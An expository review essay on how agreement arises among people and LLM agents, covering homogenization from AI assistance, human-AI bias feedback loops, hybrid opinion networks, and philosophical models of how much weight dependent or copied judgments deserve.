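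Another experiment tested whether agents follow *balance theory*, which predicts, for example, that people become enemies of their friends' enemies. The original prompt listed who was friends with whom. In the new version, agents had to work this out from conversation, and the share of balanced relationships fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Agents given the original prompt often mentioned balance theory by name in their reasoning. This supports Barrie and Törnberg's concern more directly than their own questions to the models did, since the agents used the theory while making their choices. But agents who have to infer relationships will sometimes get them wrong, which could also reduce balance.

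A study of how messages change as they pass along a chain had told agents to be as accurate as possible. Without this instruction, the messages changed faster. One result did hold up, in a simulation of how friendships form. A few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest when agents chose friends by talking to them and could no longer see how many friends each one had.

The fifth experiment is the most relevant to herding. In the original, a single agent received a count of how many others had chosen each answer to a question. In the new version, the agent learned their views in a discussion. The odds that the agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original. *The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the herding was probably an artifact of the method. That goes too far, because a count makes a majority much more obvious than a conversation does, so agents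 in the discussion may have been less sure what the others thought. An agent that changes its answer because of a count has also been influenced, whether or not people would react in the same way.

The six standards in *The PIMMUR Principles* apply to studies that make claims about human behavior, not to those that ask only how groups of machines behave. Some of the rules would hinder the second kind of study. Hussain and Nielbo's use of scripted peers, for example, breaks the Interaction rule, but it allowed them to measure influence. Awareness is also less of a problem if deployed agents would recognize the same situation in real use.

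For claims about people, *The PIMMUR Principles* suggests using models trained only on historical texts, such as those written before 1950. Researchers developed the naming game decades later, so these texts could not describe it. If a population of such models still formed conventions, memorized research on the game could not explain the result. The test would work only if the models could follow the instructions well enough to play.

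## Groups that mix people and AI models

When two people who have never met ask the same chatbot a question and repeat its answer, whether this counts as herding depends on who belongs to the group. If the group is only the two people, neither influenced the other, and their agreement has a common cause in the chatbot. If the chatbot is also a member, as it would be on a review panel where it has a vote, both people have herded behind it, because it changed what they said. It is therefore more useful to ask whether people would still agree if they could not see one another's answers, and whether they would still agree if they could not consult the model.

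### Ten analysts

Suppose ten analysts forecast companies' earnings without seeing one another's forecasts. Four consult the same model, three consult a different model each, and three consult none. If all ten make similar mistakes, there are several possible sources, and each needs its own comparison:

| Possible source of the agreement | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| A model changed an analyst's forecast | Changes after consulting the model, against changes by analysts who reconsider without it |
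| Analysts used the same model | Pairs who used the same model, against pairs who used different models |
| Different models make the same errors | Pairs who used different models, against pairs who used none |
| Analysts have the same training and news | Pairs who used no model, against what chance would produce |
| Analysts influenced one another | Panels that see each other's forecasts, against panels that do not, with equal access to models |

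The second and third comparisons can give very different results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, and the errors of each pair of models had an average correlation of 0.77. Suppose that analysts' own errors and models' errors are both typically about 10 cents per share, and that all these errors are unrelated except that the models' errors correlate with one another at 0.77. If each analyst who consults a model averages its estimate with her own, half the variance of her error comes from the model. The errors of two analysts who used the same model then correlate at 0.5, and the errors of two who used different models correlate at 0.385. Switching to different models would therefore remove less than a quarter of the correlation.

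Consulting a model reduces each analyst's typical error from 10 cents to about 7. But if all ten analysts use the same model, the typical error of their average rises from 3.2 cents to 5.2, because averaging does not remove the model's error.

These comparisons work only if an experimenter decides at random who uses which model, because analysts who choose the same model may also work at the same firm. The experimenter would also need many such panels, since this one has only six pairs of analysts who used the same model, 15 pairs who used different models and three pairs in which neither analyst used a model.

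A model can also carry one analyst's opinion to another. If it searches the web and finds a forecast the first analyst published, the second may adopt that forecast without knowing its source. This is social influence, even though the analysts had no direct contact. Giving some analysts a version of the model without web search would help detect this influence.

### Do people who write with a model become more alike?

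Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had people write two short essays, one argumentative and one creative. One group wrote without AI, a second had either Claude or ChatGPT, and a third had both. Another model extracted the main ideas from each essay, and the researchers measured how similar the ideas were across writers. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant (*p* = 0.033) and 0.737 with two, nearly the same as without AI.

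The increase with one assistant is small, and it does not show how much of the similarity came from using the same model, because the researchers pooled Claude users with ChatGPT users. They could use the same data to compare pairs of people who used the same assistant with pairs who used different ones. The result for two assistants could come from adding a second model or from giving the assistants specialized roles, such as raising counterarguments or checking evidence. Testing two copies of one model in the same roles would show whether the second model mattered. The researchers also excluded 172 of the 419 people they recruited, mostly for failing an attention check or writing too little, which could have made the groups less comparable.

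When people consult a model may matter more than whether they do. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group wrote without AI. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing each of its own. A third wrote its own metaphor first, and GPT-4o then suggested ways to explain it. The table gives the average similarity between a metaphor and the rest of its group's metaphors on the same topic:

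| Writers | No AI | GPT-4o suggests metaphors | GPT-4o suggests explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other writers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became significantly more alike only when the model supplied them. The writers never saw one another's work, so the extra similarity came from the model's influence on each of them separately. But when Dong and Yakura compared the explanations as well as the metaphors, the third group's texts were also significantly more alike than those of people who wrote alone. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a similar pattern in programs that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science website. The code had become more alike in its wording, but there was no evidence that the approaches had. A researcher who measures only wording could mistake a shared style for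 shared ideas.

Dong and Yakura argue that having people use AI models from different companies would not restore variety, because the models' replies are so similar. That is plausible, but all the writers who had AI help used GPT-4o, so the study did not test this on people.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found that using AI made people's creative work slightly more alike across 19 studies. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the effect at about a third of a standard deviation. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the two researchers also found preliminary evidence that the effect persists when people move on to new tasks without AI.

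### A bias that passes from people to AI and back

If a model's influence persists, an answer someone gives before consulting it may already reflect earlier consultations. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured this directly. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

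The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a program cannot predict individual answers well, it can still improve its score by favoring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by changing the training data. When they trained the program on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias, it chose "more sad" every time.

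Another 50 people first judged faces on their own, as a baseline, and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups of faces. Each time, they gave an initial answer, saw the program's and had a chance to change theirs. Their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. In the human-only control, participants saw other people's answers instead of the program's, and their rate of "more sad" answers hardly changed (50.6% to 51.45%, *p* = 0.48).

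That control differs from the main experiment in two ways. Participants knew that the answers came from people, and those answers were also less biased than the program's. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more groups with false labels:

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
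| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

The label strongly affected whether people changed an answer immediately, but the bias they learned depended more on the answers themselves. In a separate test with no partner, people changed only 4% of their answers, so reconsidering alone cannot explain most of the changes.

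Participants who worked with the AI never met, but they drifted toward the same mistake. An investigator who saw only their first answers from the last block might think they were independent judgments. For the ten analysts, a forecast recorded just before a consultation shows what that consultation changed, but a baseline unaffected by the model would have to come from before they first used it.

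People are also poor at judging this influence. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from an accurate algorithm and a biased one. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had changed their judgments by the same amount.

People who never consult a model may still see its output. Glickman and Sharot showed participants pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants then picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before seeing the pictures. The rate did not rise among people who had seen abstract patterns instead. The three analysts who consult no model may have read commentary that a model wrote.

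### Networks of people and agents

In the experiments above, AI advised people but was not a member of the group. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI agents have the same role. The network is a grid of 25 positions, each starting with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position reads the statements from that position and its neighbors, picks the one they think the group is most likely to accept, and rewrites it. Participants do not know whether a person or an AI wrote what they read.

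The method has two advantages for tracing influence. The researchers decide who is next to whom, so homophily cannot explain why neighbors agree, and they have a record of every statement a participant saw. They compared a network of people, networks of Grok agents, and a network with equal numbers of each. Another model scored the statements as −1 (against), 0 (neutral) or 1 (for). Polarization is the variance of these scores:

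| Network | Final polarization | Final correlation between neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only (average of 21 runs) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Mixed | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks only once each and call the results preliminary. The published confidence interval for the Grok runs implies that final polarization varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.3. That is more than the difference between the human and mixed networks, so the difference could be due to chance. The correlation between neighbors is also hard to interpret, because the researchers placed the supporting statements in the top half of the grid and the opposing ones in the bottom half. Neighbors therefore agreed at the start, and a high correlation at the end could partly reflect that arrangement.

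Final polarization also varied with the instructions. It was 0.57 when the researchers asked Grok agents for their own opinions and 0.36 when they asked what the group would accept. To measure how much of the convergence came from contact, the researchers could add a network in which each participant sees only the previous statement from the same position on the grid, so that opinions could not spread between positions.

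Mixing people and AI can also increase variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had 879 people and GPT-4o agents pass stories along a similar grid for 25 rounds. Every position began with the same story, about a man named John whose cat has his missing key. Stories in the AI-only network were the most varied at first but became more alike as many drifted toward themes such as dreams and the cosmos. Stories in the human-only network stayed close to John, the cat and the key. Stories in the mixed network became more varied over time and were the most varied at the end.

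Part of that variety could come from putting two kinds of writer in one network. A larger follow-up with 1,363 people, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, addresses this by analyzing the people's stories separately. These were substantially more varied in mixed networks than in human-only ones, which suggests that contact with AI changed what people wrote. The AI-only result is more ambiguous because the agents may have copied cosmic themes from their neighbors, or GPT-4o may tend to add them to any story it rewrites many times. Running separate chains of GPT-4o agents that all start with John's story would help distinguish these explanations.

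### When nobody records who used AI

Outside experiments, researchers often do not know who consulted a model. Spiro looked for signs that models had influenced forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But they were also moving toward the eventual outcomes, as one would expect when news arrives. After Spiro controlled for this, the models' forecasts had no significant effect (*p* = 0.36).

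The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so its result is weak evidence that the models had no influence. The forecasts also came from models that did not exist in early 2023, when Spiro measured the crowd's new position. Forecasters could have followed the original ChatGPT without moving toward its successors' forecasts.

Resemblance between people and models is also a poor test of whether models have influenced people. Spiro compared the kinds of question on which each group's forecasts were too high or too low, and the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 even before ChatGPT existed. The figure is imprecise because there were only five categories of question. Models could have acquired people's biases by learning from human writing.

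Undisclosed AI use can also affect the no-AI group in an experiment. Most of the experiments above recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11% of Prolific workers said, when asked directly, that they had ever used AI to help with a study. A more anonymous method put the figure at 14%. But when 408 weekly ChatGPT users shared their chat histories, the histories showed that 68% had done so. The groups are not directly comparable, but 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, the share of all surveyed workers who had used AI on a study would be at least 43%.

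Sehgal and colleagues found that workers had help from ChatGPT on only 1% of 712,930 submissions, though they could not see whether workers used other AI services. A little hidden AI use has a limited effect on measures that compare pairs of people. If 10% of a no-AI group secretly uses the same model, only about 1% of pairs consist of two users, but this rises to about a quarter if half the group uses it. Dong and Yakura ended sessions in which writers twice switched to another browser tab, including 24 in the no-AI group, but this would not stop anyone from using a phone.

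If researchers do not record which AI models people use, they cannot assume that people kept apart answer independently, because those people may all consult the same model. The researchers also cannot compare users of the same model with users of different ones. In date-shuffling tests, the release of a new model can look like copying between friends, as a model update can on Chirper.ai.

Hidden AI use is less of a problem for the parallel-worlds test. Random assignment should make it about equally common in every world, so, like other common causes, it can't explain why different answers win in different worlds, except through chance differences. If the same answer wins everywhere, researchers can't tell from that alone whether people reached it themselves or got it from a model. To find out, they would also have to randomize access to the model and record the output each person received.

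## How much weight an agreement deserves

An editor with nine approvals seldom knows whether the reviewers copied one another, but she may have a rough idea of how likely it is, and she can use that to decide how much to trust their agreement. In the simplest case, two reviewers judge a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability *a* when judging alone. The second copies the first with probability *c* and otherwise judges alone.

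If the first report is right, the second matches it when the second reporter copies, or when she judges alone and is also right. If the first report is wrong, the second matches it when she copies, or when she makes the same mistake alone. The first report multiplies the odds on its answer by *a*/(1−*a*), and a matching second report multiplies them again by

[*c* + (1−*c*)*a*] / [*c* + (1−*c*)(1−*a*)]

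If each reporter's own judgment is right 70% of the time (*a* = 0.7) and the odds start even, one report makes its answer 70% likely. A second report that agrees raises this to 84% if the reporters judged separately, or to 75% if the second reporter copies the first half the time (*c* = 0.5). If the second reporter always copies, the probability stays at 70%.

Copying does not reduce the weight of a disagreement. A second reporter who contradicts the first cannot have copied, so the probability of copying, *c*, cancels out and the odds return to even. In a group whose members often copy, one dissent therefore counts for more than one further agreement.

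The formula extends to nine reviewers if each of the other eight may copy the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an "opinion leader" model. With *a* at 0.7 and *c* at 0.5, nine approvals make the paper 95% likely to be sound, compared with 99.95% if all nine judged alone. The nine approvals provide about as much evidence as three and a half independent ones.

An experimenter can estimate *c* by showing people an answer that contradicts their own and counting how often they switch. But the formula assumes that they switch equally often whether the other answer is right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about what to conclude when a follower is more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one.

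### Followers who would agree whatever the truth

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts and is tempted to side with the one who has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from theirs.

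Let *X* be the guru's belief in a claim *H*, and *Y* a follower's belief in it. Together they multiply the odds on *H* by

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

The first factor is the guru's contribution and the second is the follower's. A blind follower always agrees with the guru, whether *H* is true or false, so the second factor is 1. It is also 1 for a follower who adopts only 80% or 40% of the guru's beliefs, as long as the rate is the same for true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. The reporter who copies half the time is not one, because she uses her own judgment the rest of the time, which makes her more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one.

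Goldman describes two ways a second believer can add support for a claim. She may reach the belief by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or she may hear the first believer's reasons, think of objections he never considered, and agree only after answering them. In both cases she might have rejected the claim if it had been false.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume that one expert's opinion has no bearing on whether another shares it. Goldman answered that two experts in a field very often owe their views to some third expert, even if neither influenced the other. Language models from different companies share errors, which supports his caution. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

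### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), rejects the general claim that a dependent opinion adds nothing, and gives a qualified defense of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain that his objection concerns followers who have good reason to trust their source. For example, people who repeat a particular meteorologist's predictions may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at forecasting the weather themselves.

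Such followers can make a forecast more credible, but only up to a limit. Suppose half of all meteorologists are right 90% of the time and the other half guess, with a 50% chance of being right. A forecast from a randomly chosen meteorologist is then right 70% of the time. A follower can tell the two kinds apart 80% of the time, and repeats only the forecasts of those she considers good. When she repeats a forecast, the meteorologist is 80% likely to be a good one, and the forecast is 82% likely to be right (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). A second follower who repeated it after assessing the meteorologist separately would raise this to 88%. No number of followers could raise it above 90%, because they provide evidence only about the meteorologist, and even a good one is wrong 10% of the time.

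Goldman's formula also gives 82%. Good meteorologists make most of the right forecasts, so the follower repeats 59% of right forecasts and only 30% of wrong ones. She is therefore not a non-discriminating reflector, even though she never thinks about the weather and would have repeated the opposite forecast if the same person had made it. Coady's example counts more against applying Goldman's argument hastily than against the formula.

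Jennifer Lackey made a broader case in 2013. She calls a follower's dependence on a source *autonomous* if the follower assesses the source's reliability, watches for signs of error and compares its claims with her existing beliefs. Lackey holds that such a follower adds support even when her belief rests entirely on the source. She agrees that a follower who does none of this, like a small child who accepts whatever her parents tell her, adds nothing. But she attributes this to the follower's irrationality rather than her dependence. On this view, there is no need for a special rule that discounts the dependent opinions of equally competent people.

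### Could anyone have predicted the agreement?

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), replies with the example of a logic exam. You don't know the answer to a question, so you look at the papers of three equally good students. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other, but Chad copied from Beth. If he copied blindly, you have no reason to prefer their answer to Anna's. If he checked what he copied and caught half of Beth's mistakes, he agrees with all her right answers but only half her wrong ones, so his agreement doubles the odds that she is right.

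The table compares these followers when the first reporter is right 70% of the time:

| Second reporter | Multiplies the odds by | Chance that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 1.00 | 70% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise judges alone | 1.31 | 75% |
| Repeats only sources she judges competent | 1.95 | 82% |
| Copies, then catches half the mistakes | 2.00 | 82% |
| Judges alone | 2.33 | 84% |

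A checker's agreement would add more support than that of someone who judged alone if the checker caught more than 57% of the mistakes and never changed a right answer. Real followers do change right answers, and copies of GPT-4o switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one almost as often as from a wrong answer to a peer's right one.

Lackey, Coady and Barnett can all accept the table's verdicts on the discerning followers, and Goldman's formula produces them. But Barnett and Lackey disagree about whether dependent opinions need to be discounted at all. Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, each 90% reliable and impossible to misapply. Dawn uses one method and decides that a chicken is female, while millions of other people use the other and decide that it is male. Nobody has copied anyone, and everyone is equally rational and accurate, so Lackey's explanation does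 not apply. Yet an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions of opinions reached by the same method count as one.

In Barnett's account, the weight of an agreement depends on whether one could have expected it in advance. A second belief depends completely on a first if, given the first, one could have been certain that the second would match it. Nine copies of a model that always gave identical answers would meet this condition even if they never communicated.

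This account also applies to followers who assess their sources. If Chad copies Beth, that is evidence that he considers her reliable, but only if you didn't already know that he does. His good opinion of her would count just as much if he had missed the exam.

An opinion can be unpredictable and still deserve no weight. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is right five times in six, Chad is right 72% of the time, and nobody can be sure what he will write. But for someone who has seen Beth's answer, Chad's shows only whether he rolled a six. Similarly, a student who adopts the majority answer of three friends, each right five times in six and working separately, will be right 93% of the time. She is more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds no information for someone who has seen all three of theirs.

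Some agreements deserve more weight than agreement between independent sources. If two students, Beth and Chad, are each right five times in six but have different weak subjects, they may never both be wrong on the same question. In that case, they would always be right when they agreed, whereas two equally accurate, independent students would be right 96% of the time when they agreed.

### Independent readers of misleading evidence

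Reviewers who read the same evidence separately, like the millions of people looking at the same chicken in Barnett's example, can form opinions that are independent given that evidence. A larger group still converges only on what the evidence suggests, which can be wrong, as when the doctors in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example all rely on the same misleading pregnancy test.

Suppose the evidence available to reviewers points to the right answer for 80% of papers, and each reviewer reads it correctly 90% of the time. One reviewer is right 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The majority of nine is right 79.9% of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 80%. An editor can't tell from the vote whether the evidence is misleading, because the majority will be about 90% of a large panel whether it is right or wrong. The editor should therefore be 80% confident in the majority's answer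 whether the vote is 900 to 100 or 9,000 to 1,000.

New evidence would help much more than new readers of the same evidence. If another reviewer who is also right 74% of the time, but has entirely separate evidence, agreed with the majority, the editor's confidence should rise from 80% to 92%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a possible exception to the ceiling, which is a group whose members each generate new evidence, such as doctors who each run their own test on a patient. Even then, the tests may all have the same flaw.

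The encyclopedia also describes a dilemma in applying Condorcet's theorem. If we hold fixed nearly everything the voters share, their votes are independent, but in misleading circumstances they are usually wrong. If we hold less fixed, their errors are correlated again.

A larger group can do worse than a smaller one even when most problems are easy. Suppose 60% of problems are easy, and people are right 90% of the time on those and 40% of the time on the rest. One person is right 70% of the time and a majority vote of nine people 71%, but a majority vote of 101 is right only about 61% of the time. The large group nearly always solves the easy problems and nearly always fails on the hard ones, where a single person is sometimes right.

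### Does influence make groups less accurate?

Agreement that results partly from influence deserves less weight than agreement between independent judges, but the influence may still have improved the answer. Two well-known experiments appear to give conflicting results on how often it does.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about geography and crime statistics. The students were in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw nothing, the group's average estimate, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. When students saw others' estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate.

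Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 1,360 people in groups of 40. Participants made an estimate, then revised it twice after seeing the average estimate of their neighbors in a network. Control groups revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. In decentralized networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbors, estimates became more alike and the group mean became more accurate. Groups in centralized networks, where one person was connected to everyone else, were more likely to become less accurate.

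#### Better individuals, same average

It helps to separate the accuracy of individuals from that of their average. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the mean + variance of the estimates

Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people estimate 60, 90 and 120. Their mean is 90. If each moves halfway to the mean, the estimates become 75, 90 and 105. The average squared error falls from 700 to 250, but the mean is still 90. Influence has made people more accurate on average by reducing their differences, without making the group's estimate any better.

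In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016), participants estimated proportions in groups of six. The median individual error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 before they saw one another's answers to 10.0 after one exchange and 9.8 after two. These figures alone do not show whether the group means improved.

The mean can improve if less accurate people change their minds more. In the example, if the person who said 60 moves to 90 and the others keep their answers, the mean becomes 100. Becker and his colleagues found that their less accurate participants did tend to change their answers more, which explains how a decentralized group can improve even though nobody knows who is right.

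In a centralized network, the result depends heavily on the person in the middle, who can help the group but also exposes it to one person's mistake. If the other two people move halfway towards the one who said 60, the mean falls to 75. If they move halfway towards the one who said 120, it rises to 105, which is closer to the truth than the original mean of 90.

#### Why the experiments disagree

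Centralization does not explain why Lorenz and his colleagues found no improvement, since every student in a group received the same kind of information. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured a group's accuracy. Some of the Zurich students guessed so high that the mean of their first estimates of Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometer, although the median was 130 and the right answer was 184. Lorenz and his colleagues therefore averaged the logarithms of the estimates, which limits the effect of extreme guesses. If a few people replace extreme guesses with more reasonable ones, the ordinary mean can improve a lot while the typical estimate barely changes.

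*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether influence helps depends on the combination of how centralized the network is and how the first estimates are distributed. These results therefore don't justify a general rule that groups should or should not talk before they answer.

Both experiments do give reason to distrust close agreement after discussion. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) warns that when a crowd is biased, influence gathers its estimates more tightly around the biased value. If the three people above move halfway to their mean a second time, they end at 82.5, 90 and 97.5. Their estimates are then a quarter as spread out as at the start, and their range no longer includes the right answer. The first estimates are a better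 guide to the group's uncertainty, even if the final ones are more accurate.
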